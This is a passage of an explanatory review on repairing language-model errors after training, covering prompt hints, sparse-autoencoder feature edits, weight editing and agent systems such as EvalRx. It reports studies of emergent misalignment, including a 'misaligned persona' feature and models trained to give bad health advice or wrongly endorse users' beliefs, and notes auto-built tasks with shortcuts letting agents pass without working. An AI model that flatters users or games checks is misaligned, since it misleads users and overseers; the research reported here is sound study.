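The losses on GSM8K come mostly from two very small Qwen models. With random errors, one model's accuracy fell from 50.3% to 13.8% and the other's from 24.8% to 1.4%. The test counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required tags, and the longer prompt may have caused these models to omit them. For the other nine models, random errors changed accuracy by an average of −0.2 points, compared with +1.5 for the complete system.

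Explanations that a person had written and tested did much better than untested ones written by GPT-4o mini. The two sets differed in both author and testing, so it's unclear which made the difference. If it was the testing, software could do this step without a person, by writing explanations and discarding those that don't work.

The choice of summary mattered about as much as the choice of errors. Even with good explanations, a middle-ranked summary gave less than half the gain of the top-ranked one on CounterBench and ReasonIF. A developer could also choose by testing all 50 summaries on labelled questions, but the researchers don't report how that would compare.

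### Explanations of broken proofs

FLEx uses old explanations on new questions. An explanation can also accompany the failure a model is supposed to repair, and then its quality matters a great deal. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Chess and colleagues, 2026) studies mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program called a compiler checks every step. Published Lean proofs are nearly always correct, so the researchers created broken ones by taking 39,492 correct proofs and replacing a theorem, a command or one or more lines with something similar but wrong. This produced 260,000 broken proofs, each with the compiler's error message. DeepSeek-V3, a larger language model, wrote an explanation and a suggested fix for each.

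The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to explain the error in a broken proof and write the corrected proof. With a single attempt at each of 1,835 held-out broken proofs, it corrected 27.4%, up from 1.1% before training. When trained to write only the corrected proof, it corrected 31.2%. The two other models they trained also did better when trained without explanations, one by 2.1 percentage points and the other by 5.0.

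In another test, DeepSeek received broken proofs with explanations of their errors. It repaired 4% of the proofs with explanations from the untrained Qwen model and 29% with explanations from the trained one. Wang and colleagues call this a small demonstration. The trained model had learned from texts that often name the exact replacement, such as which theorem to use instead, so its explanations may have contained much of the solution. Even with these explanations, DeepSeek did slightly worse than the small model trained only to repair proofs. Someone who wants corrected proofs and has 260,000 training examples therefore doesn't need explanations. They are more useful when a person has to understand the error or when a model can't be retrained.

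Unlike the other tasks in this section, Lean has a compiler that rejects every failed repair, so a bad explanation wastes an attempt but can't replace a correct proof with a wrong one.

### Does the hint have to be true?

A hint can raise accuracy because it is true, but also because it adds examples, shows the expected format, or makes the model look at the question more carefully. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) traced the origin of a false hint that raised accuracy. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet answer questions, criticise the answers and rewrite its own instructions. One task used puzzles about who is lying, where the right answer is occasionally "unknown". When criticising an answer to one of these "unknown" puzzles, the model wrongly claimed that the puzzle had a definite solution. The rewritten instructions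 then stated that puzzles about who is lying always have definite answers.

This is false, but it raised accuracy because it stopped Claude from answering "unknown" far too often. When the feedback was based on the real answers, the rewritten prompts usually contained milder, more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown", but Claude often gave up anyway. The false rule should produce broken cases among the few puzzles that have no solution, and it would be harmful in a collection with many such puzzles.

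Melcer and colleagues also deliberately gave the system wrong reference answers. On the puzzles, difficult science questions and arithmetic with invented symbols, the resulting prompts were not significantly worse than those based on right answers. With 30 runs for the main comparisons, the experiment had about a 79% chance of detecting a large difference, so it could have missed a smaller one. Feedback still helped on the puzzles and the arithmetic, where it worked better than simply asking Claude to improve the prompt. The researchers think that such prompts mostly teach format and general habits and rarely contain anything learned from a particular question.

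A more direct test is to compare the explanation with a placebo, a prompt of the same form that lacks the information. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) gave a small model four attempts at each of 40 programming tasks it had previously failed to solve. The model passed the tests on 10 tasks when the prompt included information about earlier errors, and on 12 with the placebo. In a separate comparison, it solved 8 tasks after brief training on error information, 8 without training, and 10 after training on errors matched to the wrong tasks. These numbers are too small to prove that the information is worthless, and İşcan doesn't claim that it is.

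Examples can also replace explanations. Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* that models solved mathematical problems better, on average, when the prompt showed wrong and right answers side by side than when it also explained the mistakes. But in FLEx, right solutions without explanations were almost useless. The results may differ because GPT-4o mini had summarized the FLEx solutions, so the models never saw the examples themselves. FLEx also adds little when the prompt already contains a good example. On ReasonIF, adding FLEx to a prompt with a similar solved question raised the score by only 0.03 points.

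AMPLIFY probably helps partly by drawing the model's attention to relevant details. After seeing examples with key words, GPT-3.5 listed key words of its own before answering. One question described a machine that short-circuits when a black and a red wire touch the battery together, and added that the red wire was never supposed to touch it. With ordinary prompts, GPT-3.5 missed this detail and wrongly answered that the red wire had not caused the short circuit. With AMPLIFY, it listed "never supposed" among the key words and answered correctly. Random key words may also prompt a model to list key words before answering, which would explain why they lowered Mistral's score by only three points.

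True content seems to matter in FLEx, where a person had tested the explanations, and in the Lean study, where the explanations described the actual error. But the explanations mostly convey something true about the task. On CounterBench, summaries based on the failures of ten other models changed the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by between −0.1 and +6.7 points, while the summary based on its own failures raised it by 8.1. Most of the advice therefore helped a model whose errors it did not describe. A test using equally long and well-written explanations from a different task would show how much of the gain depends on the content.

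### The human work

| Method | What people had to do |
|---|---|
| Patches | Read 10–20 errors for each group of inputs, write 1–7 patches, and write templates for the extra training |
| AMPLIFY | Label the examples from which the software picks errors |
| FLEx | Label the training questions, then write and test 4–11 explanations for each model and task |
| Self-critique | Write the general instructions |
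| Lean repair | Supply correct proofs and design the ways of breaking them |

FLEx needed about 230 successful explanations across all eleven models and three tasks, or seven for each model on each task. The researchers don't say how many attempts these took. Summaries partly transfer between models, so a company that replaces its model could try the old summary before paying for new explanations.

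People still have to check for answers that the summary changed from right to wrong, because Krishna et al. and Avsian et al. report only net accuracy. The Qwen model with 32 billion parameters had 11 wrong answers left when it rose to 96.3% on ReasonIF, so the summary can have made at most 11 right answers wrong. For the largest Gemma model, which rose from 75.0% to 76.7%, that number could be as high as 70.

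## Can changing internal features correct an answer?

A hint in the prompt works only if the model uses it. A developer with access to the model's internal activity can also change that activity directly while the model computes an answer. This too is a post hoc correction, because the weights don't change. The developer must first find which part of the activity represents the concept causing the error, and many recent attempts use sparse autoencoders for this.

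### How to edit a feature

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, x. In Qwen3-8B the list has 4,096 numbers, and people can seldom interpret any one of them alone. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild x from a few features chosen from a large set. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of sparse autoencoders that the Qwen team trained for its own models, has about 65,000 features for each layer of Qwen3-8B. Only 50 or 100 of them are active for any one token.

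The usual calculation has two steps:

z = σ(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)

rebuilt x = b₁ + W₂z

The matrix W₁ turns x into one number per feature, and σ typically sets negative numbers to zero. The resulting numbers, z, are the activations, which measure how strongly each feature is present. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, so the second line adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation. The b's are offsets that the network learns. Training minimises

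squared difference between x and rebuilt x + λ × sum of the activations

where a larger λ makes active features more costly and so leaves fewer of them. (Qwen's version simply keeps the 50 or 100 largest activations.)

To edit a feature, the developer chooses a target activation and shifts x along the feature's direction:

new x = x + (target − activation) × direction

A target of zero removes the feature, and a target above the current activation strengthens it. The model then continues its computation from the new x.

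Suppose a language model classifies the review "Great dinner on Friday", and a feature for weekdays has an activation of 3. If each unit of that feature lowers the score for "positive" by 0.5, removing the feature raises the score by 1.5. In a real model, the edit also changes what the later layers compute, so the effect may be larger, smaller or reversed. The edit also doesn't change the part of x that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, which can still cause the error.

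### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

The best evidence that such edits can correct a bug comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by recognising gender alone. The researchers then tried to repair it with a procedure they call SHIFT:

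1. Software finds the features that contribute most to the classifier's predictions.
2. A person looks at the texts that activate each feature and decides whether it has anything to do with the task.
3. The software sets the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If desired, the classifier trains again on the same biased data, now without those features.

Removing each feature in turn to measure its effect would take too long, so the software estimates all the effects together:

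change in loss if the feature is removed ≈ −activation × sensitivity of the loss to the feature

(Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version, which averages the sensitivity over ten points between zero and the actual activation.)

This produced 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote language associated with women. The table shows results on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The second column shows how often the predictions matched the person's gender, where 50% would mean the classifier ignored it. The concept bottleneck is a rival method that classifies a biography using only how closely it matches a list of concepts.

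| Classifier | Profession right (%) | Matches gender (%) | Profession right, worst of the four groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

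With further training, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although it used no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. Choosing the features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them with software that had the balanced labels. Reading 67 features is far less work than reading thousands of biographies. The researchers tried to repeat the procedure with single neurons, but gave up because almost none of the neurons made sense to them.

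The people who judged the features had planted the bug themselves, so they knew to suspect gender. Gender is also about as easy to recognise as the snow behind the wolves in the 2016 experiment. The comparison doesn't include the simplest repair, deleting names and pronouns from the biographies before training. SHIFT would be more valuable for a cue that nobody could remove by deleting a list of words.

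### When an expert corrects a concept

A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, and people have to interpret them afterwards. In a concept bottleneck model, experts first choose the concepts and label them in the training data. The model learns to predict those concepts, then computes its answer from them alone.

A bottleneck for restaurant reviews might rate the food, the service and the price. If it rates the food in "Great dinner on Friday" as bad, a reader can change that rating to good, and the software recalculates the label. The reader can predict what the correction will do because only the ratings can influence the label.

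Lee and colleagues, who argue for explanations that could be proved wrong, cite a 2020 experiment in which a model's predictions from X-rays of knees with osteoarthritis improved significantly after medical experts corrected its concepts. But experts first had to label the concepts, and concepts chosen for one task often don't transfer to another, or even to a different dataset for the same task. Correcting a concept by hand also fixes only the current case, so if the model misreads "Friday" in the next review, someone has to notice and correct it again.

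### Sieve and the unwanted regular expressions

The failures in most of these experiments come from researchers, but Tilde Research's *Sieve*, a December 2024 project with Adam Karvonen, started from a problem at the company Benchify. Benchify used language models to write fuzz tests, which feed software many varied inputs to find faults. The tests were not supposed to contain regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns in text, but the models kept using them.

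Sieve monitors the features that become active when a model is about to write a regular expression, and shifts the model's activity away from them. The conditional version intervenes only while those features are active, which should leave the rest of the code unchanged. For the Llama 3.1 8B version, Tilde Research trained new sparse autoencoders on a billion tokens of Python code and related instructions. The training took about nine hours on one high-end graphics processor.

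The project compared the feature edits with linear probes and with steering vectors, which are directions computed from examples with and without the unwanted behaviour. It generated 200 pieces of code per method and reported "Pareto dominance" for the feature edits, meaning that no rival offered a better trade-off between the goals. Marks, first author on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, said that if the results were true, this was the first known use of sparse autoencoders on a problem that arose in practice. He said the company had already tried better prompts and had asked a second model to rewrite the code. The prompt was so long that fixing one fault in it caused others.

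Marks thought there was about a 30% chance that the team had been unlucky with its probes, since better training examples might have made them perform best. He also expected larger models to follow long instructions without internal edits. A reader of his post suggested a simpler solution, in which a program would detect a regular expression in the output, reject that piece of code and let the model try again. Benchify had not put Sieve into production at that point, so although the edit worked in a test, the case doesn't show that the company needed it.

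### Developers who examined their own models

AI developers still rarely report on faults in their own released models. The clearest example is in *Qwen-Scope*, where a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team found a feature for Chinese text among those most active on this answer and suppressed it, and the model then answered in English. This is a case study, so it doesn't show how often the edit works. For a lasting correction, the team penalised features for unwanted languages during training. It also strengthened features for repetition to produce examples of endless loops, which are otherwise rare, so that a model could learn to avoid such loops.

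OpenAI has studied a more serious failure called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad advice can make it behave badly in many other situations. OpenAI found a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o's activity that was connected with this behavior. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features for a helpful assistant that weakened after the bad training.

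These studies compared a model before and after the bad training. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, needed only the faulty model. They collected prompts to which it sometimes replied well and sometimes badly, and estimated how much each feature had contributed to each reply. The formula is close to the one in SHIFT, but it compares the feature with its average activity instead of zero:

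contribution ≈ −(sensitivity of the loss to the feature) × (activity − average activity)

The loss is low when the model assigns the reply a high probability, so a large positive contribution means that the feature made the reply more likely. Subtracting a feature's contribution to the good reply from its contribution to the bad one shows how much more the feature favored the bad reply. The researchers averaged this difference over 35 pairs of replies from a model trained to give inaccurate health information, and separately over 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. For each model, they kept the top 100 of about two million features and tested them by editing them and having GPT-5 grade the new replies.

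Suppressing many of these features made the faulty models behave better. The method found more effective features than comparing average activity did. The same feature ranked first for both faults. It responds to heated political argument, and strengthening it in a model without these faults increased misaligned replies by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%.

Those two figures measure how well the feature causes the faults, but a developer needs to know how well suppressing it removes them. The report also doesn't test how the edits affect ordinary good replies. Neither faulty model is described as a released product, and at least the first had been trained to fail. In OpenAI's earlier work, further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour, so a developer who can retrain the model may not need the edit.

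### An audit of eight multiple-choice tests

It is easy to run together three different claims about a feature:

- Its activity predicts that the answer is wrong.
- Changing it affects the answer.
- Changing it reliably turns wrong answers into right ones.

A feature that becomes active on hard questions would predict errors, but removing it wouldn't give the model the knowledge it lacks. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) tested all three claims on two small Google models, the one-billion and four-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. The eight datasets covered everyday knowledge, common misconceptions, science, medicine, fact-checking and other subjects. When the models had to reply with just a letter, the smaller one answered 43.8% of the questions correctly and the larger one 58.6%.

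The features did predict errors. Classifiers that read up to 1,000 features at the end of the prompt separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.715, where guessing would score 0.5. The score ranged from 0.630 on a fact-checking dataset to 0.865 on one where the model chooses between a supported answer and an invented one.

#### Screening out the format

A feature can predict errors for trivial reasons. If a model chooses A too often, a feature that responds to the position of the right answer will be a good guide to its mistakes, but it has nothing to do with what the model knows. The researchers therefore presented the questions with three different templates and in up to four different orders of the answers. They gave each feature four scores, for how far its activity

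- depends on the letter of the right answer
- depends on the template
- changes when the answers change places
- follows the topic, length or wording of the text.

They ranked the features on each of the four scores and took a feature's highest rank as its risk. A feature failed if it ranked above the 80th percentile on any score. This test is strict, because if the four rankings were unrelated, 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of all features would fail it in any one setting.

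Of 81,304 candidate features, 2,205 passed this test and several others, such as predicting errors in at least two datasets. The researchers took the 300 with the strongest evidence and chose 55 of them, mostly because the feature's direction pushed the model towards the right letter or its strongest competitor.

#### What the edits did

The researchers edited one feature at a time on test questions where it was especially active. They tried five edits each time: removing the feature, setting it to its average, and strengthening it by three different amounts. For comparison, they made the same edits to random features that were active on the test questions.

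They measured the margin, which is the score of the right letter minus that of the highest-scoring wrong letter. An answer changes from wrong to right when the margin rises above zero. The table combines the results for edits to the question and the answer options, and lists edits at the end of the prompt separately. HalluSAE is a rival method for choosing features.

| Features | Place of the edit | Edits | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Average size of the change in margin |
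|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | Question and options | 41,280 | 35 | 36 | 0.187 |
| Random | Question and options | 28,545 | 8 | 13 | 0.146 |
| Selected | End of prompt | 2,500 | 2 | 9 | 0.154 |
| Random | End of prompt | 9,950 | 18 | 22 | 0.237 |
| HalluSAE | End of prompt | 3,650 | 5 | 9 | 1.760 |

Editing the selected features moved the margin more than editing random ones at the question and options, which gives the second claim some support there, but moved it less at the end of the prompt. Stronger edits had larger effects on average, but in almost half the cases the effect didn't grow steadily with the strength of the edit.

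The third claim has little support. Editing the selected features corrected a wrong answer in 0.189% of attempts, compared with 0.058% for random features. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but 0.189% is only about one success in 530 attempts. The 35 successes came from just 14 combinations of a feature and a prompt, because five edits to the same feature on the same prompt count separately. Editing the same features also turned 36 right answers into wrong ones, so accuracy didn't improve. Whether an edit raised or lowered the margin was also unstable when the researchers changed the template or the order of the answers.

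Even editing the text of the correct option, which requires already knowing the answer, fixed six cases and broke nine.

#### HalluSAE

Chen and colleagues developed HalluSAE in 2026 to detect false statements. Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted it to the models and layers they were studying, so their results may not match the original's. The method chooses features at the end of the prompt, just before the model writes its answer letter. These features predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.775, but random sets of features reached 0.761.

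Of the 711 features that HalluSAE used, 679 (95.5%) failed the screening in every setting where the method used them, far more than the 59% expected if the rankings were unrelated. This high failure rate is plausible because activity at the end of the prompt must largely relate to which letter comes next. A typical HalluSAE feature was active on 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.1% for the selected features.

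Editing HalluSAE's features moved the margin by 1.760 on average, more than eleven times as much as editing the selected features in the same place. But it did not correct answers at a detectably higher rate than editing selected or random features. A feature can therefore predict errors and strongly influence the answer without helping to correct it.

#### Why SHIFT did better

SHIFT removed 55 features together, while the audit changed one at a time, and changing several at once might achieve more. The errors also had different causes. Most of the profession classifier's failures came from one planted bug, its reliance on gender, and its input contained plenty of valid evidence about the person's job. Once gender was removed, the classifier used that evidence instead. A small model that gets a medical question wrong may have no better evidence to use.

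### Features that detect words

Misleading labels add to the problem. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied features that other methods would pick out as signs of reasoning because they are more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45–90% of these features also became active when the researchers inserted a few typical words into text that contained no reasoning, so a feature labelled "reasoning" may simply respond to a word such as "wait". For the remaining features, a language model found texts without reasoning that activated the feature, or reworded real reasoning so that it no longer activated the feature. None of the features passed every test, and strengthening them in a small trial barely changed the models' results.

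Ma and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder's penalty on active features is partly responsible. In a simplified model, the penalty subtracts a fixed amount, say 0.2, from every activation and removes any that fall below zero. A cue word with a strength of 1 keeps an activation of 0.8. If the reasoning has the same overall strength but is spread evenly over 100 directions, each direction has a strength of only 0.1 (because 100 × 0.1² = 1), so the penalty removes them all.

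Editing a feature can introduce errors even when its label is accurate. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) edited features for the roles that variables play in a program, such as holding the largest value so far. In one hand-picked example, an edit turned a program that only returned zero into a search that passed all three of its tests. But removing these features generally affected more than the intended role and made considerably more programs incorrect.

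### Where a fact is and where to edit it

The same gap between diagnosis and repair appears when researchers edit weights. Hase and colleagues studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. To locate a fact, they used a method called causal tracing:

1. Give the model a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activity.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the name. In this example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 92.3% to 0.1%.
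3. Restore the original activity in a few neighbouring layers and see how far the probability recovers.

Layers that restore the answer seem to carry the fact, so one would expect an edit to work best there. The usual layer for the editing method ROME was chosen partly for this reason. ROME changes one weight matrix so that the model names a different city.

At ROME's usual layer, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average success scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, models and datasets.

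In a version of the task that resembled causal tracing more closely, the noise stayed in place and the edit had to make the model give the *right* answer anyway. Here the tracing results were somewhat related to whether the edit succeeded, though the choice of layer still mattered much more. Tracing seems to measure where information about the fact passes through the network, while an edit can override that information at many other points.

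Later work has not settled whether finding the component responsible for an answer helps to correct it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still organises more than 200 papers into a sequence that begins with finding that component. The sign errors described earlier, where untouched layers compensated for an edit, give reason to doubt this approach. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) counts fact editing among the field's successes, because the methods grew out of research on how layers store information. Both views can be right, since the research showed what kind of edit might work, even though tracing a particular fact didn't show where to make it.

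### Competition from prompts and fine-tuning

Editing a model's internal features may work but still do worse than a simpler method. AxBench (Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of making a model bring a chosen concept into its answers. A language model grades whether the concept appears, whether the answer still fits the request and whether it reads well, and the benchmark combines these grades into a score between 0 and 2. On a Gemma 2 model with nine billion parameters, prompting scored 1.07 and sparse autoencoder features scored 0.14. Orgad and colleagues take the benchmark to show that prompting and fine-tuning often beat methods based on interpretability.

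Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, object that the benchmark's features were badly chosen and labelled. With better choices, sparse autoencoders performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. But their method needs examples labelled for whether the concept is present, which removes part of the appeal of features learned without labels.

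AxBench doesn't measure whether answers become more accurate, so it is only indirect evidence about corrections. Its results suggest trying a prompt first when one can state the fault in a sentence, such as "Don't use regular expressions". Editing features makes more sense when the prompt is already overloaded, as at Benchify, or when nobody has yet identified the misleading cue. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* promoted feature edits as potentially much more powerful than prompting or fine-tuning, but in February 2026 the company marked its demonstration interface for them as deprecated.

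### Useful actions and claims that can fail

Results like these have led Orgad and colleagues to argue that interpretability research should be judged by the decisions and changes it makes possible. They ask how precisely a paper describes the action it recommends and how well it tests that action. A good correction should beat prompting and fine-tuning, work in different settings and leave the model's other abilities intact. They accept exploratory research, but they think the field rewards new methods too much and practical tests too little. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable.

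Lee and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the other paper, ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They list three common problems with blaming a fault on a feature: editing the feature also changes other behaviour, the feature has different effects on similar inputs, or another feature would explain the fault equally well. For example, if every doctor in a dataset is a man, nobody can tell from that dataset whether a neuron responds to doctors or to men. The features in the October audit had different effects on similar inputs.

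The Chinese text in the Qwen answer would be a good case for applying the standards from both papers. If the feature causes the fault, suppressing it should remove the Chinese from hundreds of other answers that mix languages, and suppressing a different kind of feature that is equally active should not. Suppressing the feature that causes the fault should also ruin answers for users who asked for a translation into Chinese, so the developer would need a rule for when to apply the edit. Together, the edit and the rule would have to work better than adding "Answer in English" to the prompt.

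## Can AI agents run diagnosis and repair with little human help?

In the experiments on internal features, researchers chose which features to examine, how to edit them and which questions to test the edits on. An AI agent that has access to a model and questions with known answers can now make many of these choices itself. Some agents only diagnose failures, and others also repair the model and check the result.

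### Tests built from explanations

EvalTree and ErrorMap describe past failures, while *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the explanation of one failure to create new tasks that should produce the same error. The models studied are themselves agents, which can make a mistake at any point in a long series of steps. If a report is missing at the end of a run, the agent may have been unable to compute the figures, or it may have computed them and stopped before saving the file, and these two errors need different corrections.

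ProbeAgent starts from a benchmark task that an agent has failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then does the following:

1. It builds a variant of the task, with a working environment, a program that checks the outcome, and a reference solution.
2. It runs the agent on the variant. If the agent fails, it writes an explanation that names the wrong or missing action, the condition that triggered it and a corrective action.
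3. It builds "sibling" tasks that keep the triggering condition but change the subject, data or file format, and runs the same agent on them. For example, a table to analyse might become a database to query, but the agent still has to save its result.
4. It groups failures with similar causes and writes a failure pattern for each group. The pattern must fit every failure in the group and none of the most similar failures outside it.

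An explanation passes if the error recurs in at least two thirds of the siblings and at least three siblings were tested. The search produced 239 explanations and began testing 119 of them, but 25 of these had too few siblings to judge. Of the other 94, 20 passed, 26 had an error that recurred less often, and 48 had an error that never recurred. An explanation whose error never recurs may still be right about the original run, because the agent may have made the error by chance or only in that setting. But correcting that error would probably help little elsewhere.

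Huang and colleagues tested 22 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, starting from 14 tasks in areas such as programming, customer service and law. They collected 1,244 failures in 565 groups and obtained a usable description for 536 of them. Two people accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to 30 failures and rejected 83.3% of similar descriptions taken from other groups. The descriptions are much more specific than ordinary categories. ProbeAgent divided the 264 failures that a fixed list of categories put under "incomplete" among 163 groups. However, 361 of the 565 groups contain a single failure, so most descriptions don't yet describe a pattern.

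Automatically built tasks also contain mistakes. In 565 of 1,451 rounds of building, a reviewing model found a shortcut that would let an agent pass without doing the work. When the researchers checked 20 finished environments by hand, six had a wrong expected answer or an unclear output format, so an agent may fail such a task without having done anything wrong.

ProbeAgent explains failures without repairing them. Each explanation includes a proposed corrective action, but the system never gives this action to the agent to see whether the agent then succeeds. The sibling tasks would be good held-out data for this test.

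### The five stages of EvalRx

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EvalRx*, built a system that goes on to repair the model. It works with text, images and sound, and starts from questions with known answers, some of which it sets aside for a final check. An agent (Claude Code with Opus 5 in the main experiments) then works through five stages:

1. Probe the model. The agent takes many measurements of each answer, such as whether it changes when the question is reworded. If it has access to the network, it can also measure attention and other internal activity. It can write a new measuring program when the existing ones don't fit.
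2. Search for signals. Statistical tests pick out the measurements that differ between right and wrong answers.
3. Write one to three testable diagnoses. Each names a cause, the cases it applies to, the expected direction of the effect, the test and the smallest effect that counts. The agent fixes all this before it runs the test.
4. Run the test. The verdict is "supported", "refuted" or "inconclusive".
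5. Try repairs, starting with the cheapest kind. The best candidate then competes with the unchanged model on the questions set aside at the start.

For the restaurant classifier, a testable claim for the third stage would be that deleting the weekday makes the score more positive in at least 20% of the reviews that mention one, while deleting another word of similar length does not. "Weekdays confuse the model" would be too vague.

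### Where to make the repair

EvalRx distinguishes four places for a repair.

| Place | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instructions | Tell the model to copy the given words exactly |
| Scaffold | The steps around the model, such as extra calls, tools or preparation of the input | Have the model transcribe a chart before answering |
| Internals | The model's activity while it computes an answer | Change how much attention goes to part of an image |
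| Weights | The model itself | Fine-tune it on new examples |

EvalRx requires a person to approve any change to the model's weights. Its other repairs don't change the weights, so a developer can easily undo them.

The system first tries the repairs that take less effort, but these don't always suit the failure. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026), an optimiser diagnosed failures and revised the prompt. Accuracy tended to rise most when the model had misread what a question required or quoted the wrong part of a passage. The remedy for such errors can be written as a rule. Harder mathematical errors and unfamiliar conventions of a specialist field may need something other than a new prompt. These are associations, so they don't prove that the type of failure caused the difference in improvement.

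In FLEx, a person had to write and test the explanations behind a prompt repair, whereas EvalRx has the agent do both. Of the three repairs that Liu and colleagues describe in detail, one changed a prompt and two changed scaffolds, so they give no evidence about repairs to a model's internals or weights.

### Why testing many diagnoses produces false finds

A statistical test yields a p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the one observed. Researchers often accept a result if its p-value is below 0.05. If an agent tests 20 worthless diagnoses by this rule, one will pass on average, and the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. An agent that can test dozens of ideas in an hour will therefore nearly always find one that passes, even if all of them are worthless.

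The Benjamini-Hochberg correction makes the limit stricter according to how many tests there are:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one a limit of (its rank ÷ number of tests) × 0.05.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is within its limit, and accept that diagnosis and all those before it.

Suppose the agent tests ten diagnoses of the restaurant classifier, involving weekdays, capital letters, exclamation marks and so on.

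| Rank | p-value | Limit | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.020 | No |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | No |
| 6–10 | above 0.1 | 0.030–0.050 | No |

Without the correction, the agent would have accepted five diagnoses instead of three. If the tests are independent, the correction keeps the expected share of accepted diagnoses that are false at or below 5%, though any single accepted diagnosis can still be false.

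### The chart-reading case

EvalRx improved the accuracy of language models in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, with an average gain of 4.7 percentage points across all 16. The tasks were sorting words, judging causes, school mathematics and multi-step questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained the most, 16.0 points on sorting words. With a different agent, Google's Antigravity running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12 of the 16 combinations improved, by 5.1 points on average. Accuracy also rose in 10 of 12 combinations with images and six of eight with sound. The system keeps the unchanged model when a repair fails the final check, so a harmful repair should count in these averages as no change rather than a loss.

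The clearest case is Gemma-4-E2B, a small Google model, answering questions about charts. The agent took 26 measurements and sent nine signals to statistical screening. One remained significant after correction for multiple testing, with a p-value of about 0.000001. It would have passed even if all 26 measurements had counted as tests, which would have set the limit for the smallest p-value at 0.05 ÷ 26 = 0.0019. The repair was a scaffold that has the model transcribe the chart and then zoom in on details. Accuracy rose from 49.2% to 79.7%, with 45 cases fixed and six broken.

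Only these 51 cases can show whether the repair made a difference, because the other answers were either right both times or wrong both times. If the repair had no real effect, each changed answer would be equally likely to be a fixed or a broken case, like heads or tails. McNemar's test measures how far the result departs from this:

(fixed − broken)² ÷ (fixed + broken) = (45 − 6)² ÷ 51 = 1,521 ÷ 51 ≈ 29.8

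Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 29.8 or higher less than once in ten million times.

The same net gain can be strong or weak evidence. A change that fixes 20 reviews and breaks 14 scores 6² ÷ 34 = 1.1, while one that fixes six and breaks none scores 6² ÷ 6 = 6.0. (With so few changes it is better to compute the coin-toss probability exactly. Six out of six in either direction has a probability of 3.1%.)

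A repair can clearly improve accuracy and still break many answers that were correct. When EvalRx told a small Nemotron model to copy words exactly while sorting them, accuracy rose from 12.0% to 25.6%, with 22 answers fixed and five broken. The test statistic is 10.7, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. But these figures imply that only 15 of 125 answers were correct before the repair, and it broke a third of those 15. In the chart case, the repair broke six of 63 correct answers.

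### A gain without a supported diagnosis

The same Gemma model also improved at answering questions about sound recordings, from 43.0% to 60.2%, with a scaffold that has it verify an answer before committing to it. The scaffold fixed 30 cases and broke eight, for a McNemar statistic of (30 − 8)² ÷ 38 = 12.7. None of the diagnoses passed its test. Two were inconclusive, and the agent refuted a third, that the model relied on expectations from language. Liu and colleagues present the result as a working repair with an unknown cause.

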